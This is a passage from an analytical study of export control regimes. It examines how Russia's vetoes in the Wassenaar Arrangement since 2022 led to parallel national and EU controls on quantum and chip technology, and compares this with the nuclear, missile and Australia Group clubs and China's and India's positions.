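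Members of the other three clubs, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group, have agreed to consult a government that has refused a sale before approving a similar one. Russia belongs to the first two, so its membership does not by itself prevent such a rule. But the rule is milder than the American proposal, because a government may still approve the sale after consulting. Russia may also have accepted a rule already in place when it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, years after that club was founded.

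The other export control clubs cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that could carry them. Lipson thinks governments accept tighter limits on these exports because the norms against such weapons are stronger. Many Wassenaar members sell tanks, aircraft and machine tools as a normal business, and they would lose more orders if the rules limited undercutting. This difference could explain Wassenaar's weaker rule on undercutting even if Russia had no influence on it.

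The consensus rule made Wassenaar hard to reform. Most members wanted fuller reporting in 1999, and a majority vote would probably have produced it. One government told GAO that agreement was easier in the Australia Group because Russia was not a member. But the United States also valued its veto, which State and Commerce department officials said protected them from proposals they disliked. Beck and colleagues recommended replacing all four clubs with a single one that would not decide everything by consensus. Such a club could have outvoted Russia, but it would still have depended on Russian officials to carry out decisions their government opposed.

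Even under a different voting rule for the list, each government would still have been free to license listed goods. American machine tool makers considered this freedom the main problem. *Wassenaar Failure*, a trade association column in American Machinist, reports that in the mid to late 1990s the United States refused nearly half of the applications to sell machine tools to China, while European governments approved almost all of theirs. The column gives no source for these figures, and the association represented companies that were losing orders and wanted looser controls.

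Even if the figures are accurate, they may exaggerate the difference in policy. GAO found that several countries, including France, informally discouraged exporters from applying for licences they were unlikely to get, so a high approval rate may leave out sales that officials had already stopped. Some of the European approvals may date from before Wassenaar began operating in late 1996. The column's broader claim is more credible, because US government witnesses and later Commerce Department research also found that European governments were more willing to sell to China.

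Repeated attempts to name countries of concern, or even regions of unrest, failed. The members informally agreed on the most worrying countries, but Russia's deliveries to Iran showed the limits of that agreement. Leaving export decisions to each member would have been less damaging if they had shared a target. Had they all regarded the same Chinese factories as dangerous, each could have refused to supply them without a COCOM-style veto.

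Members other than Russia were also involved in disputes over sensitive exports. Between 1998 and 2002 the State Department sent at least 34 diplomatic notes to 11 other members of the four clubs, questioning whether their planned sales fitted their commitments. Russia made it harder for Wassenaar's members to learn about one another's exports and to tighten their rules. But even without Russia in the group, the United States and its European allies would still have lacked a common policy on selling advanced machines to China.

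## Russia's vetoes since 2022 and the controls adopted without it

In February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a fellow member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The other members could restrict their own exports to Russia without the group's approval, and many did. That May the EU removed Russia from its general export authorisations, which let firms send certain listed goods to approved destinations without a separate licence for each sale, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). But the other members could not take away Russia's vote on the control list. Russia has since used that vote to block new entries, while most other members wanted to control quantum computers and the latest chipmaking equipment. In 2024 they began to adopt such controls outside the group.

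### What Russia has blocked

No public document lists Russia's vetoes, because the members keep their discussions confidential and the chair's statement after each annual plenary covers only what they agreed. SIPRI writes that Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals for new entries since 2022. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from its 2026 yearbook, attributes the failure of several additions to a Russian veto.

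European officials have openly blamed Russia. In May 2024 Valdis Dombrovskis, then the European Commission's top trade official, spoke of controls "agreed at multilateral level but where formal adoption is blocked by Russia", according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). The wording implies that the other members had accepted the proposals. A memorandum attached to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025) explains that the clubs made few list changes in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour. The Commission had a reason to blame Russia, since Russian obstruction was its main argument for wider EU controls. But the 26 EU governments that belong to Wassenaar could have contradicted its account.

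It is less certain which proposals Russia stopped. SIPRI names quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) as technologies that members discussed in Wassenaar and later controlled on their own. According to a European Parliament research briefing, summarised in WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), a 2025 update of the EU list included technologies that Russia had blocked. The additions included chipmaking and testing equipment, advanced computing chips and quantum computers. Russia therefore probably blocked proposals in each of these fields, although the exact texts and the dates of its objections are not public.

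The EU update is an imperfect guide because it also contained changes that the clubs had agreed in 2024. For instance, WorldECR mentions the addition of peptide synthesisers, laboratory machines that assemble short chains of amino acids. The Australia Group, where Russia has no vote, normally handles such equipment.

### Applications from the Balkans

Montenegro, a NATO member, began its bid to join Wassenaar about ten years ago and believes it has met all the formal conditions. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), a republished Radio Free Europe report, quotes a document in which the Montenegrin government accuses Russia of "obstructing the process of accepting new members for some time". The Russian embassy did not respond to questions about it. Applicants do not attend members' discussions, so the Montenegrin government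 presumably learned of the obstruction from others.

The evidence that Russia blocked Albania is weaker. The European Commission reported that one participating country had blocked the completion of Albania's accession, without naming it. Russia is an obvious suspect, though any of the 42 members could have done it. A military analyst told Radio Free Europe that Serbia is waiting too. Serbia has much closer ties with Moscow than Montenegro does, so its wait fits the Montenegrin claim that Russia is holding up new members in general.

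No country has joined the Wassenaar Arrangement since India in December 2017, more than four years before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, so the halt in admissions may not have begun with the war. At the December 2025 plenary, members only "reviewed the progress" of current applications, according to the Arrangement.

### How a veto in Vienna reached national law

The EU's list of dual-use items, like many national ones, follows the clubs' lists. Under Article 17 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, the Commission may amend the list in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of the clubs or by ratifying treaties. The EU itself is a member only of the Australia Group, while Wassenaar's members are individual states. The Commission concluded that it had no authority to adopt EU-wide controls independently of the clubs, except on surveillance technology. If Russia kept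 an item off the Wassenaar list, it normally stayed off the EU list too.

An EU country could still put the item on a national list, and by 2025 more than half of EU countries had some extra controls. But goods move freely within the EU, so such a control is easy to avoid. If only France controls a quantum computing component, a French company needs a licence to sell it to China but not to a customer elsewhere in the EU. That customer can then send it on to China. Dombrovskis warned about this loophole in 2024.

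EU law offers a partial remedy. The Commission publishes the national lists, and any other EU country can then choose whether to require licences for the same items, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. Table.Media's *Fragmented EU export control regime hinders companies* (March 2024) reported that member states were updating their lists without much coordination.

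The United States had no such legal difficulty, because it had long controlled items that no club listed. But it needed other governments to adopt the same controls, with or without a Wassenaar decision, to keep buyers from turning to foreign competitors.

### Parallel controls in 2024

These are plurilateral controls, which several willing states adopt in parallel outside the established clubs. The Washington think tank CSIS gives a timeline of national measures in its analysis *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, by Altynay Junusova and William Reinsch, a former US under secretary of commerce. The main ones were the following.

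| Date in 2024 | Government | Subject of the new controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | France | Quantum computing and advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors and additive manufacturing |
| 19 June | Canada | Quantum computing and advanced semiconductors |
| 1 July | Italy | Semiconductors and quantum technologies |
| 6 September | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, advanced transistors and additive manufacturing |
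| 7 September | Netherlands | Advanced chipmaking equipment |
| 8 September | Japan | Semiconductors, quantum computing and scanning electron microscopes |
| 3 October | Norway | "Critical goods and technologies" |

Each government acted under its own law, but the measures overlap too much to be a coincidence. Japan said it wanted to supplement Wassenaar, and Norway stressed that its controls would work only if as many countries as possible introduced the same ones.

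The American rule of 6 September also gave other governments a reason to adopt equivalent controls, because the US Commerce Department created a licence exemption for exports to countries with such controls. An American company could send a listed quantum computer to Japan without a licence, for example, if Japan controlled the same type of machine and qualified for the exemption. Japanese officials would then review any later attempt to export the computer from Japan. If the buyer's country had no such control, the American company still had to apply for a licence.

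By late 2024, nine European countries, Japan and Australia had introduced or announced similar controls, according to CSIS. The exemption covered 24 technologies, but not every country qualified for all of them.

The American exemption requires more of a partner than most of COCOM's deals with neutral countries did, because the partner has to control the technology itself, including what its own companies make.

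Unlike Wassenaar, the system allows no government to veto an addition, but it also has no agreed common list. The United States decides which foreign controls count as equivalent and can change the exemption on its own. CSIS warns that the exemption depends on knowing which companies make the technology, since a supplier the partners overlook can keep selling. If partner countries do not adopt equivalent controls, the United States may again apply its own rules to foreign companies.

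### How the EU listed items without Wassenaar

EU governments at first considered a new law that would allow temporary additions to the EU list, and in May 2024 their ministers asked for further analysis of it. The Commission then found a way to use the power it already had.

On 23 May 2025 the EU member states informed the European Commission that they had all accepted, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", commitments to control additional items. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) cites this notice as a reason for changing the EU control list. Article 17 requires a commitment that states have accepted as members of an export control club, and the Commission treated these commitments as sufficient even though Wassenaar had not added the items to its own list.

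This is a generous reading of Article 17. If EU governments can create the necessary commitment by declaring it among themselves, the link to the clubs hardly limits what the Commission may list. The Commission can argue that Article 17 refers to what the member states have accepted, not what Russia has. The Council and the European Parliament also had two months to object, and the regulation passed. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* says that the clubs could not agree unanimously on the new items but that EU member states had endorsed them.

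The regulation took effect on 15 November 2025 and is binding in all 27 EU countries, including Cyprus, which does not belong to Wassenaar. It added controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, advanced computing chips, high-temperature coatings and additive manufacturing machines. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* reported, citing the Financial Times, that this was the first time since the 2022 invasion that the Commission had acted without international consensus.

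The EU numbered its additional controls separately, as the "500 series", according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. Exporters can therefore tell which entries Wassenaar members have not agreed on, but they can't tell from the number whether the reason was a Russian veto, another member's objection or unfinished negotiations.

The Commission used the same method a year later. According to The Brussels Times, the update it announced on 14 September 2026 combined decisions that three of the clubs had made in 2025 with further commitments by EU states within Wassenaar. *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade software company AEB, identifies the update as Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, which took effect on 20 November.

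The new regulation expanded entry 3B501, which covers chipmaking equipment, to include machines for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for cleaning single wafers, and for developing and inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography. A mask carries the pattern that the lithography machine prints onto the chip. Entry 3A501 now covers more integrated circuits, including, according to The Brussels Times, chips with one or more digital processing units. Additions outside electronics include equipment for 3D printing with energetic materials, such as explosives and propellants.

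In July 2026 the Commission argued for a five-year extension of its power to amend the list. In the accompanying report, it described its past updates as implementing both club decisions and EU states' commitments as members of Wassenaar, so it apparently regards implementing those commitments as an ordinary use of the power.

The EU still relies on unanimity among its member states, but Russia no longer has a say. The Commission acted on the basis that every member state had accepted the new commitments, so one reluctant government could probably have kept an item off the list. Each EU country still issues its own licences, so two of them can reach different decisions about the same Chinese buyer.

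Britain amends its list separately through regulations that the government lays before Parliament. The latest set, which updates its military and dual-use controls, was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

### How much the vetoes have cost

By the end of 2025, at least 32 of Wassenaar's 42 members had adopted their own controls on some of these technologies. They were the 26 that belong to the EU, plus the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and Norway. So a majority vote would probably have put at least some of the items on the Wassenaar list.

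This is better evidence against Russia than the disputes of the 1990s, when France and Germany also opposed several American proposals, but it does not prove that Russia was the only objector. The other nine members are Argentina, India, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine, and their responses to the blocked proposals are not public. Dombrovskis's remark suggests that they had agreed, though some may have kept quiet because Russia had already objected, as others may have done in 1999.

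The delay is easier to estimate. France acted about two years after the invasion, and the EU as a whole almost four. CSIS reports that adding a technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years, and SIPRI notes that the process is often lengthy even without a Russian veto, so some of the delay would have occurred anyway.

Parallel controls also lack some benefits of a Wassenaar listing. If Canada refuses to license a quantum computer that only national laws control, Wassenaar does not require Canada to notify anyone. Technical definitions can differ between countries, so an exporter may need a licence in one but not in another. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU complained that smaller companies struggled with conflicting national rules.

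### What the members still agree on

Russia has not stopped all changes to the lists. The EU's 2024 update mainly added items that the four clubs had agreed in 2023, according to the European Commission's *2024 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2024). The update covered all four clubs, so it does not show how many additions came from Wassenaar.

At their plenary on 3 and 4 December 2025, Wassenaar's members updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also revised their advice to companies on internal export control programmes. SIPRI's yearbook concludes that the clubs could still make incremental changes and advance technical discussions despite the war. But the chair described the 2025 changes as updates, clarifications and removals, and announced no new entry for quantum computers or advanced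 chips.

Wassenaar's technical discussions may be more useful than its published results suggest. Government experts worked there on quantum, semiconductor and additive manufacturing controls before their governments adopted them at home, so they could draw on each other's proposals even when Russia blocked a formal decision. This may help explain why so many governments introduced similar controls in 2024.

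The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, when the members planned to mark the arrangement's 30th anniversary. No outcome had been reported by 5 December.

### Why Russia keeps its seat

Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member, and the other members could not create one without Russia's consent. CSIS thinks Russia is unlikely to agree or to leave voluntarily, because membership gives it international status and lets it block proposals that could harm its interests.

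International organisations sometimes exclude a member, though CSIS calls such cases rare. It cites the South American trade bloc Mercosur, which suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016.

No treaty binds Wassenaar's members, so the others could leave and form a new club without Russia. COCOM's members all agreed to replace their club and still went more than two years without a replacement. Russia would have no reason to agree to dissolve Wassenaar, so the old club would continue to exist, with Russia and perhaps other countries still in it.

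### Wassenaar minus one

"Wassenaar minus one" refers to proposals to coordinate controls among the members other than Russia. According to CSIS, American and European officials discussed the idea in January 2024 at the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for US–EU economic talks, but reached no conclusion. CSIS considers three versions: expelling Russia, founding a new club, or keeping Wassenaar while expanding licence exemptions for countries with similar controls.

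A new club could put the 2024 controls on one list with common definitions, and its members could report the export licences they refuse under that list. It could also admit Montenegro and require warnings about Russian buyers, whom Wassenaar's reporting rules leave out because Russia is a member.

Removing Russia would not by itself stop each member from deciding which individual sales to allow. If the new club also kept the consensus rule, India and Turkey could each veto changes to the list, as Russia can now.

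Other members might also decline to join a successor. CSIS warns that trying to exclude Russia could alienate them and produce a "minus several" club. India's absence would be a substantial loss because it makes advanced technology of its own. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel already adopt controls similar to Wassenaar's without being members. A successor's members would have to persuade these governments to follow a new list from a smaller group.

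The members would also lose Russia's commitments to control the listed goods, report the arms it delivers to countries outside the club and follow the guidelines on shoulder-fired missiles. In principle, this is a serious loss because Russia is a large arms exporter, but outsiders have never been able to check its reports. SIPRI also found clear evidence that Russia has received arms from North Korea, which the UN bans from exporting them, so other governments have reason to doubt Russia's promises about arms transfers.

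European governments hesitate to join a new coalition largely because of China. They worry that it would aim its controls explicitly at China, and that Beijing would retaliate against their trade and investment. They also do not want joint controls to mainly benefit American companies. Neither concern has much to do with Russia. The same governments were more willing than Washington to sell to China in the 1990s, and they would bring that disagreement into a new club.

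European business groups disagree about how to respond to Russia's vetoes. VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 mechanical engineering companies in Germany and elsewhere in Europe, wanted member governments to carry out the proposals discussed in Wassenaar anyway. Two Swedish industry associations preferred a separate EU system. The EU's 2025 regulation is closer to VDMA's request because it uses commitments that governments made as Wassenaar members and leaves the arrangement in place.

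In April 2024 Japan's trade ministry called for a major review of export controls and raised the possibility of cooperation with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, which are not Wassenaar members. Such countries could join parallel controls immediately, without the Russian consent that Wassenaar membership would require.

Proposals for alternative clubs have failed to gain support, and the existing clubs continue to operate. SIPRI argues that this shows how much governments still need the existing clubs. That is probably part of the explanation, but parallel controls have also made a new club less urgent, because governments can now restrict quantum computers without Russia's consent and still use Wassenaar for everything they agree on.

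This combination depends on regular contact between officials, particularly American ones, because the United States administers the licence exemption. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply cut working contacts with foreign governments. A club without Russia would also need those officials to attend its meetings.

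## Nuclear, missile and chemical supplier clubs with and without Russia and China

The three other clubs also decide by consensus, but they differ in whether they include Russia and China. Both countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, only Russia belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, and neither belongs to the Australia Group. If admitting rivals were the main cause of Wassenaar's difficulties, the Nuclear Suppliers Group should have the most trouble and the Australia Group the least.

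### The Soviet Union as a founding nuclear supplier

After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on rules for nuclear exports. The other six (the United States, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) belonged to COCOM and were still withholding nuclear technology from the Soviet Union. The two sides could work together because both superpowers had nuclear weapons and wanted to keep them from others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which both had helped to write, recognises only five nuclear-armed states and commits its other parties not to acquire nuclear weapons.

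The group's first guidelines listed items that members would export only under safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Brockmann and Héau, the group was then largely inactive from 1978 to 1991. In 1992 its members added controls on dual-use items and began telling one another about refused licences. They also adopted a much stricter condition for sales of reactors and other nuclear equipment. Any buyer other than the five recognised nuclear powers now had to put all its nuclear activities under safeguards, including those unrelated to the purchase.

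World Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship* explains that members can make an exception for a country only by consensus, so one objector can block it, much as one COCOM member could block a sale. Wassenaar has no comparable rule. Russia had taken over the Soviet seat by 1992 and accepted the condition, so a club that includes a former adversary can adopt strict limits on sales if the adversary shares its aim.

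### China's reactors in Pakistan

Kerr and Boese reported in *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups* that China applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group on 26 January 2004. It joined that May. Its main difficulty was Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and keeps part of its nuclear programme outside safeguards. The 1992 rule barred members from selling reactors to Pakistan.

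China already had contracts for two reactors at Chashma, in Pakistan's Punjab province. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Pakistan* dates them to 1990 and 2000. The other members let China complete these commitments. *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs, 2011) reports that, according to people present in 2004, China listed the goods it still owed Pakistan and told the group it did not intend to sell any power reactors beyond the first two.

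In March 2010 Hibbs visited a nuclear industry exhibition in Beijing and saw two more Chashma reactors on a Chinese company's list of projects. When the group met in New Zealand that June, the United States and several other members asked China what it planned to do. Chinese officials gave only vague assurances that their exports would follow the guidelines, and the other 45 members had no common response.

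China argued that its earlier agreements with Pakistan covered the new reactors, but accounts differ on which agreement it meant. World Politics Review mentions a 1985 accord, while NTI quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson citing one from 2003. The Arms Control Association replied that other governments had widely understood the exemption to cover only the first two reactors, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms*.

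The group keeps its proceedings confidential, so outsiders cannot read what China promised, but the American government's account agrees with that of Hibbs's sources. When reports of a further reactor sale appeared, a State Department official told The Washington Times (2013) that the United States had understood in 2004 that China would sell no more reactors to the Chashma complex.

The work continued despite the objections. Construction of the third reactor officially began at the end of May 2011, a few weeks before the United States and European countries made statements on the matter at a meeting of the group, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The third reactor began supplying the grid in October 2016 and the fourth in June 2017. China also started building two reactors at Karachi. IDSA, an Indian defence think tank, wrote that a senior Chinese official had reportedly confirmed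 China's involvement in as many as six nuclear power projects in Pakistan.

An exception for Pakistan required the other members' consent, so they formally had more power over the sale than Wassenaar's members have over any sale. But China never asked for an exception. It decided for itself that the rule did not apply, as COCOM governments had done when they judged that a machine fell below the embargo's technical threshold. The group could not formally overrule China without China's agreement.

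The United States had also weakened its case. In 2008 it persuaded the group to exempt India, which, like Pakistan, had nuclear weapons and unsafeguarded facilities. China let the exemption pass but told the group that it favoured "non-discrimination". Hibbs thinks the deal with India changed how China and Pakistan saw their own trade. The United States, unlike China, had sought the group's consent, but China could reasonably doubt that the group would have given the same consent for Pakistan. China also had an older motive. According to NTI, analysts generally attribute its nuclear help for Pakistan to a wish to contain India.

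Like Russia with Iran, China described limits on its sales to one customer while seeking membership, then exceeded them once the other members could no longer block its admission. Membership may still have restrained China elsewhere. The Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls* reports that after joining, China planned to make its nuclear dual-use list identical to the group's. Nobody knows which other reactors or equipment China would have sold if it had stayed outside the group, where the 1992 rule would not have applied to it.

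### Why the missile club admitted Russia but not China

Seven Western-aligned countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. According to the Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, the founders mainly wanted to keep missile technology from the communist bloc and from countries with nuclear weapons programmes, and they saw China as a particular threat. Members should almost always refuse to export missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They judge most other listed items case by case. As in Wassenaar, each government makes its own licensing decisions.

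Russia joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1995. Two years earlier, under pressure from American sanctions, it had agreed with Washington not to transfer the technology for making cryogenic rocket engines to India. Washington also negotiated a limit on Russian sales to Iran before Russia joined the Wassenaar Arrangement.

In November 2000, according to the Danish research institute DIIS, China pledged not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. The pledge used the threshold set by the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a payload of at least 500 kilograms and a range of at least 300 kilometres. In August 2002 China issued export regulations modelled on the MTCR's guidelines, with a control list that the Arms Control Association called virtually identical to the regime's. It began talks with MTCR members in February 2004 and applied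 to join that July.

The members of the Missile Technology Control Regime met in Seoul in October 2004 and could not agree to invite China. "They're not there yet," an American official said, according to Arms Control Today's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (2004). Ten other countries, including Romania and Slovenia, also failed to get in, so the members did not exclude only a rival. They did not take up China's application at their next annual meeting, in Madrid. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* still describes the application as under review.

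The members' main concern was how China applied its rules. The Arms Control Association found that Chinese officials took a very narrow view of which dual-use goods could serve a military purpose, especially when the buyer was in a country such as Iran. They published no figures on how many licences they granted or refused, and they relied mainly on foreign intelligence to find illegal sales. Russia and Britain were more willing than the United States to acknowledge progress, but the members broadly agreed that China had to do more.

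American sanctions had already cast doubt on the pledge. In September 2001, less than a year after China made the pledge, the United States penalised a Chinese company for transferring missile technology to Pakistan (Congressional Research Service, 2005). Two years later it imposed missile sanctions on NORINCO, one of China's largest arms companies. In the weeks before the Seoul meeting, it penalised eight more Chinese companies, one over missiles and the others for unspecified deals with Iran. China rejected the accusations. The United States made these findings under its own law and published little of the evidence for them.

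The sanctions continued after the members turned China down. In late 2004 the United States again sanctioned NORINCO, along with China Great Wall Industry, a large aerospace company, over missile-related help for Iran. NORINCO offered to set up an internal compliance programme if Washington lifted the penalties, but Washington refused. The offer suggests NORINCO cared about access to the American market, regardless of how much its government wanted membership.

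Membership might have made little difference in a later case. In March 2010, according to NTI, China opened a factory in Iran to produce the Nasr-1, an anti-ship missile based on a Chinese design. Its range of about 170 kilometres is well under the club's threshold, and China's pledge covered only ballistic missiles. Even as a member, China could probably have approved the factory without breaking the club's rules on complete missiles.

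The Arms Control Association's article on Chinese membership argued that keeping China out would only encourage it to keep selling missile technology to countries of concern. The known cases do not settle this, since Chinese companies made questionable sales both before and after the missile club's members rejected China's application, and China expanded its disputed nuclear sales after joining the nuclear club. The rejection let the members keep their main source of influence and prevented China from gaining a veto over the missile list. They had been less demanding of Russia, which American officials said had lacked effective export controls when it entered the clubs.

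### Whether the Australia Group moves faster without Russia

The Australia Group began in 1985, after a UN investigation found that chemical weapons used in the Iran–Iraq War had been made with materials and equipment from Western countries. The group admitted five former Warsaw Pact states between 1991 and 1995, but Russia never became a member.

The Australia Group has kept adding items to its control lists since 2022. In June 2023 its members agreed to control dipropylamine, a chemical weapons precursor. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Chemicals and Biological Agents Updated* describes other additions that entered American law alongside it, including automated peptide synthesisers and neosaxitoxin, a nerve poison. According to the Australia Group (2024), the members revised their public criteria for listing items in 2024. They added more items in 2025.

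*The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) concludes that the group has agreed on list changes more consistently than any of the other clubs. Yet it has made no major reform in ten years, and some analysts had expected more from members with such similar views. Brockmann attributes the slow pace partly to the difficulty of writing a precise control while an item's technical features are still changing. Governments also hesitate to restrict research that might benefit their own scientists and companies, and neither problem depends on Russia.

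There is also no evidence that the group has acted faster since 2022. Russia had no vote in it before the invasion, so the war removed no obstacle. National governments can also be slow to adopt controls after the members agree on them. The United States did not add the 2023 control on dipropylamine to its regulations until December 2024, about 18 months after the group's decision.

Some of the Australia Group's advantage may also come from its procedures, although clubs whose members trust one another less might not accept them. A meeting of licensing and policy officials can usually change the lists without further approval from the annual plenary. Between meetings, members can adopt a change if nobody objects by a deadline. Australia permanently chairs the group and runs its secretariat, so the members do not have to agree on a new chair every year. The missile club apparently failed to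 agree on a chair for 2024–25.

Russia's absence has a clearer effect on what members can discuss, because exchanging warnings about Russian buyers would be much harder with Russian officials in the room. At their June 2026 meeting, members examined concerns about chemical and biological weapons activities "in and by" Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chair's statement, published by the Australia Group (2026), also raised Russia's alleged involvement in the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny and called on Russia to comply with the chemical and biological weapons treaties. Two years earlier, members had discussed how to tighten controls on their exports in response to the war in Ukraine.

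In return, the members gave up any commitment from Russia to control the listed goods. They have asked all countries to restrict exports of chloropicrin, a choking agent that Russia has allegedly used against Ukrainian forces. But Russia already belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such use, and a government willing to break that treaty would have little reason to respect a voluntary export guideline.

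### Comparing the four clubs in 2023

The year after Russia's invasion allows a rough comparison of the four clubs, because all of them had resumed their normal meetings after the pandemic. The table uses Brockmann and Héau's account.

| Club | Rivals inside | Most recent new member | Public statement after the 2023 plenary | List changes in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Russia and China | 2013 | None | Several, including new controls on heavy-water production |
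| Missile Technology Control Regime | Russia | India, 2016 | None | At least limited updates |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Russia | India, 2017 | Issued by the chair | At least limited updates |
| Australia Group | Neither | India, 2018 | Issued by the chair | Several, including a new precursor chemical |

The Nuclear Suppliers Group still added controls with both Russia and China as members. ECJU's *Upcoming updates to the UK strategic export control list* (2025) names six entries that Britain was changing to follow the group and one to follow the Australia Group. The number of entries is a poor measure of their importance, and most of the seven were adjustments, but the figures do not suggest that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had stopped working.

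The admissions column also weakens the case against Russia. Russia probably delayed some of Wassenaar's applicants, but the Australia Group, which does not include Russia, has admitted no one since 2018 either. Albania and Montenegro, both waiting to enter Wassenaar, declared in 2025 that they would follow the Australia Group's guidelines. Any government can make this declaration without the members' approval, but doing so does not give it a vote in the group.

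The missing statements fit the view that Russia is an obstacle, because the nuclear and missile clubs had also failed to agree on one in 2022. But whether a statement appears also depends on its form. Brockmann notes that the Australia Group issues its statement in the chair's name, which ensures that one always appears, although in practice the members have agreed to it. The chair of Wassenaar, which includes Russia, also issued a statement in 2023.

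Four clubs are too few to isolate the effect of membership, and only one of them includes China. The clubs also control different goods, so a rival may cooperate in one and obstruct another for reasons unrelated to membership.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from counting the proposals that Russia has vetoed or comparing the share that failed in each club. Members may drop an idea before proposing it if they expect a veto, and these cases leave no public record.

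The nuclear club adopted its strictest rule with Russia as a member, so a rival's presence does not necessarily prevent strong controls. Excluding both Russia and China does not by itself produce rapid agreement on new technology either, since the Australia Group remains cautious without them.

### Why China stayed outside Wassenaar and copied its lists

China stayed outside the other three clubs partly because members distrusted its proliferation record. SIPRI adds that Beijing's own interest in joining then declined.

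China adopted much of the clubs' control lists anyway. By late 2002 its list for biological equipment and agents was identical to the Australia Group's. Its list of military products included most of Wassenaar's items but used broader categories and vaguer definitions, which the Arms Control Association thought Chinese companies could exploit. A new export control law in 2020 and regulations in 2024 brought its lists closer to those of Wassenaar and the other clubs, according to SIPRI.

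By copying the clubs' control lists instead of joining, China can present itself as a responsible exporter and choose the entries it wants, without reporting refused licences to governments it distrusts. It gives up a vote, but a vote in Wassenaar became less useful for stopping restrictions on China as more of the new controls came from groups of willing governments outside the clubs.

China's export controls now go well beyond the lists. Since 2023 it has required licences for a growing range of critical minerals, including some that other governments do not consider dual-use. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, and of dual-use items to Japanese military users in January 2026. It also claims authority over some foreign products that contain Chinese materials, a practice it criticised when only the United States did this.

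Joining Wassenaar would not have prevented these measures, because members can control more than the list requires. China would have had to discuss its reasons with the other members, but they could not have voted down its controls.

### China's case against closed clubs

China has taken its complaint to the UN General Assembly, which adopted Chinese resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. The resolutions say that export controls unduly restrict the right of countries, particularly developing ones, to import technology for peaceful purposes. The 2022 text added that the clubs should be open to participation by all states. By 2024 China had softened this to calling for the clubs to be "transparent and inclusive", in line with their mandates.

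Support for the resolutions grew from 78 votes in 2021 to 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024, according to SIPRI. Among the clubs' own members, Russia and South Africa voted for all three. Brazil, which had just chaired both the nuclear and the missile clubs, switched from abstaining to voting in favour in 2024. Argentina moved the other way and voted against, while India and Mexico abstained each time.

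The resolutions rest partly on the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties, which recognise a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of technology for peaceful purposes. None of these treaties obliges a country to sell anything, and the nuclear treaty makes sales of sensitive technology conditional on safeguards. Western governments also reply that countries with export controls tend to trade more in advanced technology. But this correlation could arise because countries that already trade heavily in such goods have more reason to adopt controls.

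The complaint about admission is stronger, because many outsiders adopt the clubs' standards without having a vote on them, and members don't have to explain why they reject an applicant. But if the clubs admitted everyone, members would be sharing warnings about suspicious buyers with those buyers' governments.

China's conduct undercuts its argument, because it belongs to a closed club, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and has not used its seat to open the group to India. SIPRI also thinks that much of the support for the resolutions comes from anger at sanctions and national export controls, which the clubs do not decide. The votes have had little visible effect on the clubs' work, and China has continued to take part in the nuclear group's technical discussions.

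### India's admission to three clubs and not the fourth

India was once as sceptical of the clubs as China was. In 2005 it agreed to align its control lists with those of the nuclear and missile clubs and to put its civilian reactors under safeguards, in return for American civilian nuclear cooperation. It joined the missile club, Wassenaar and the Australia Group between 2016 and 2018.

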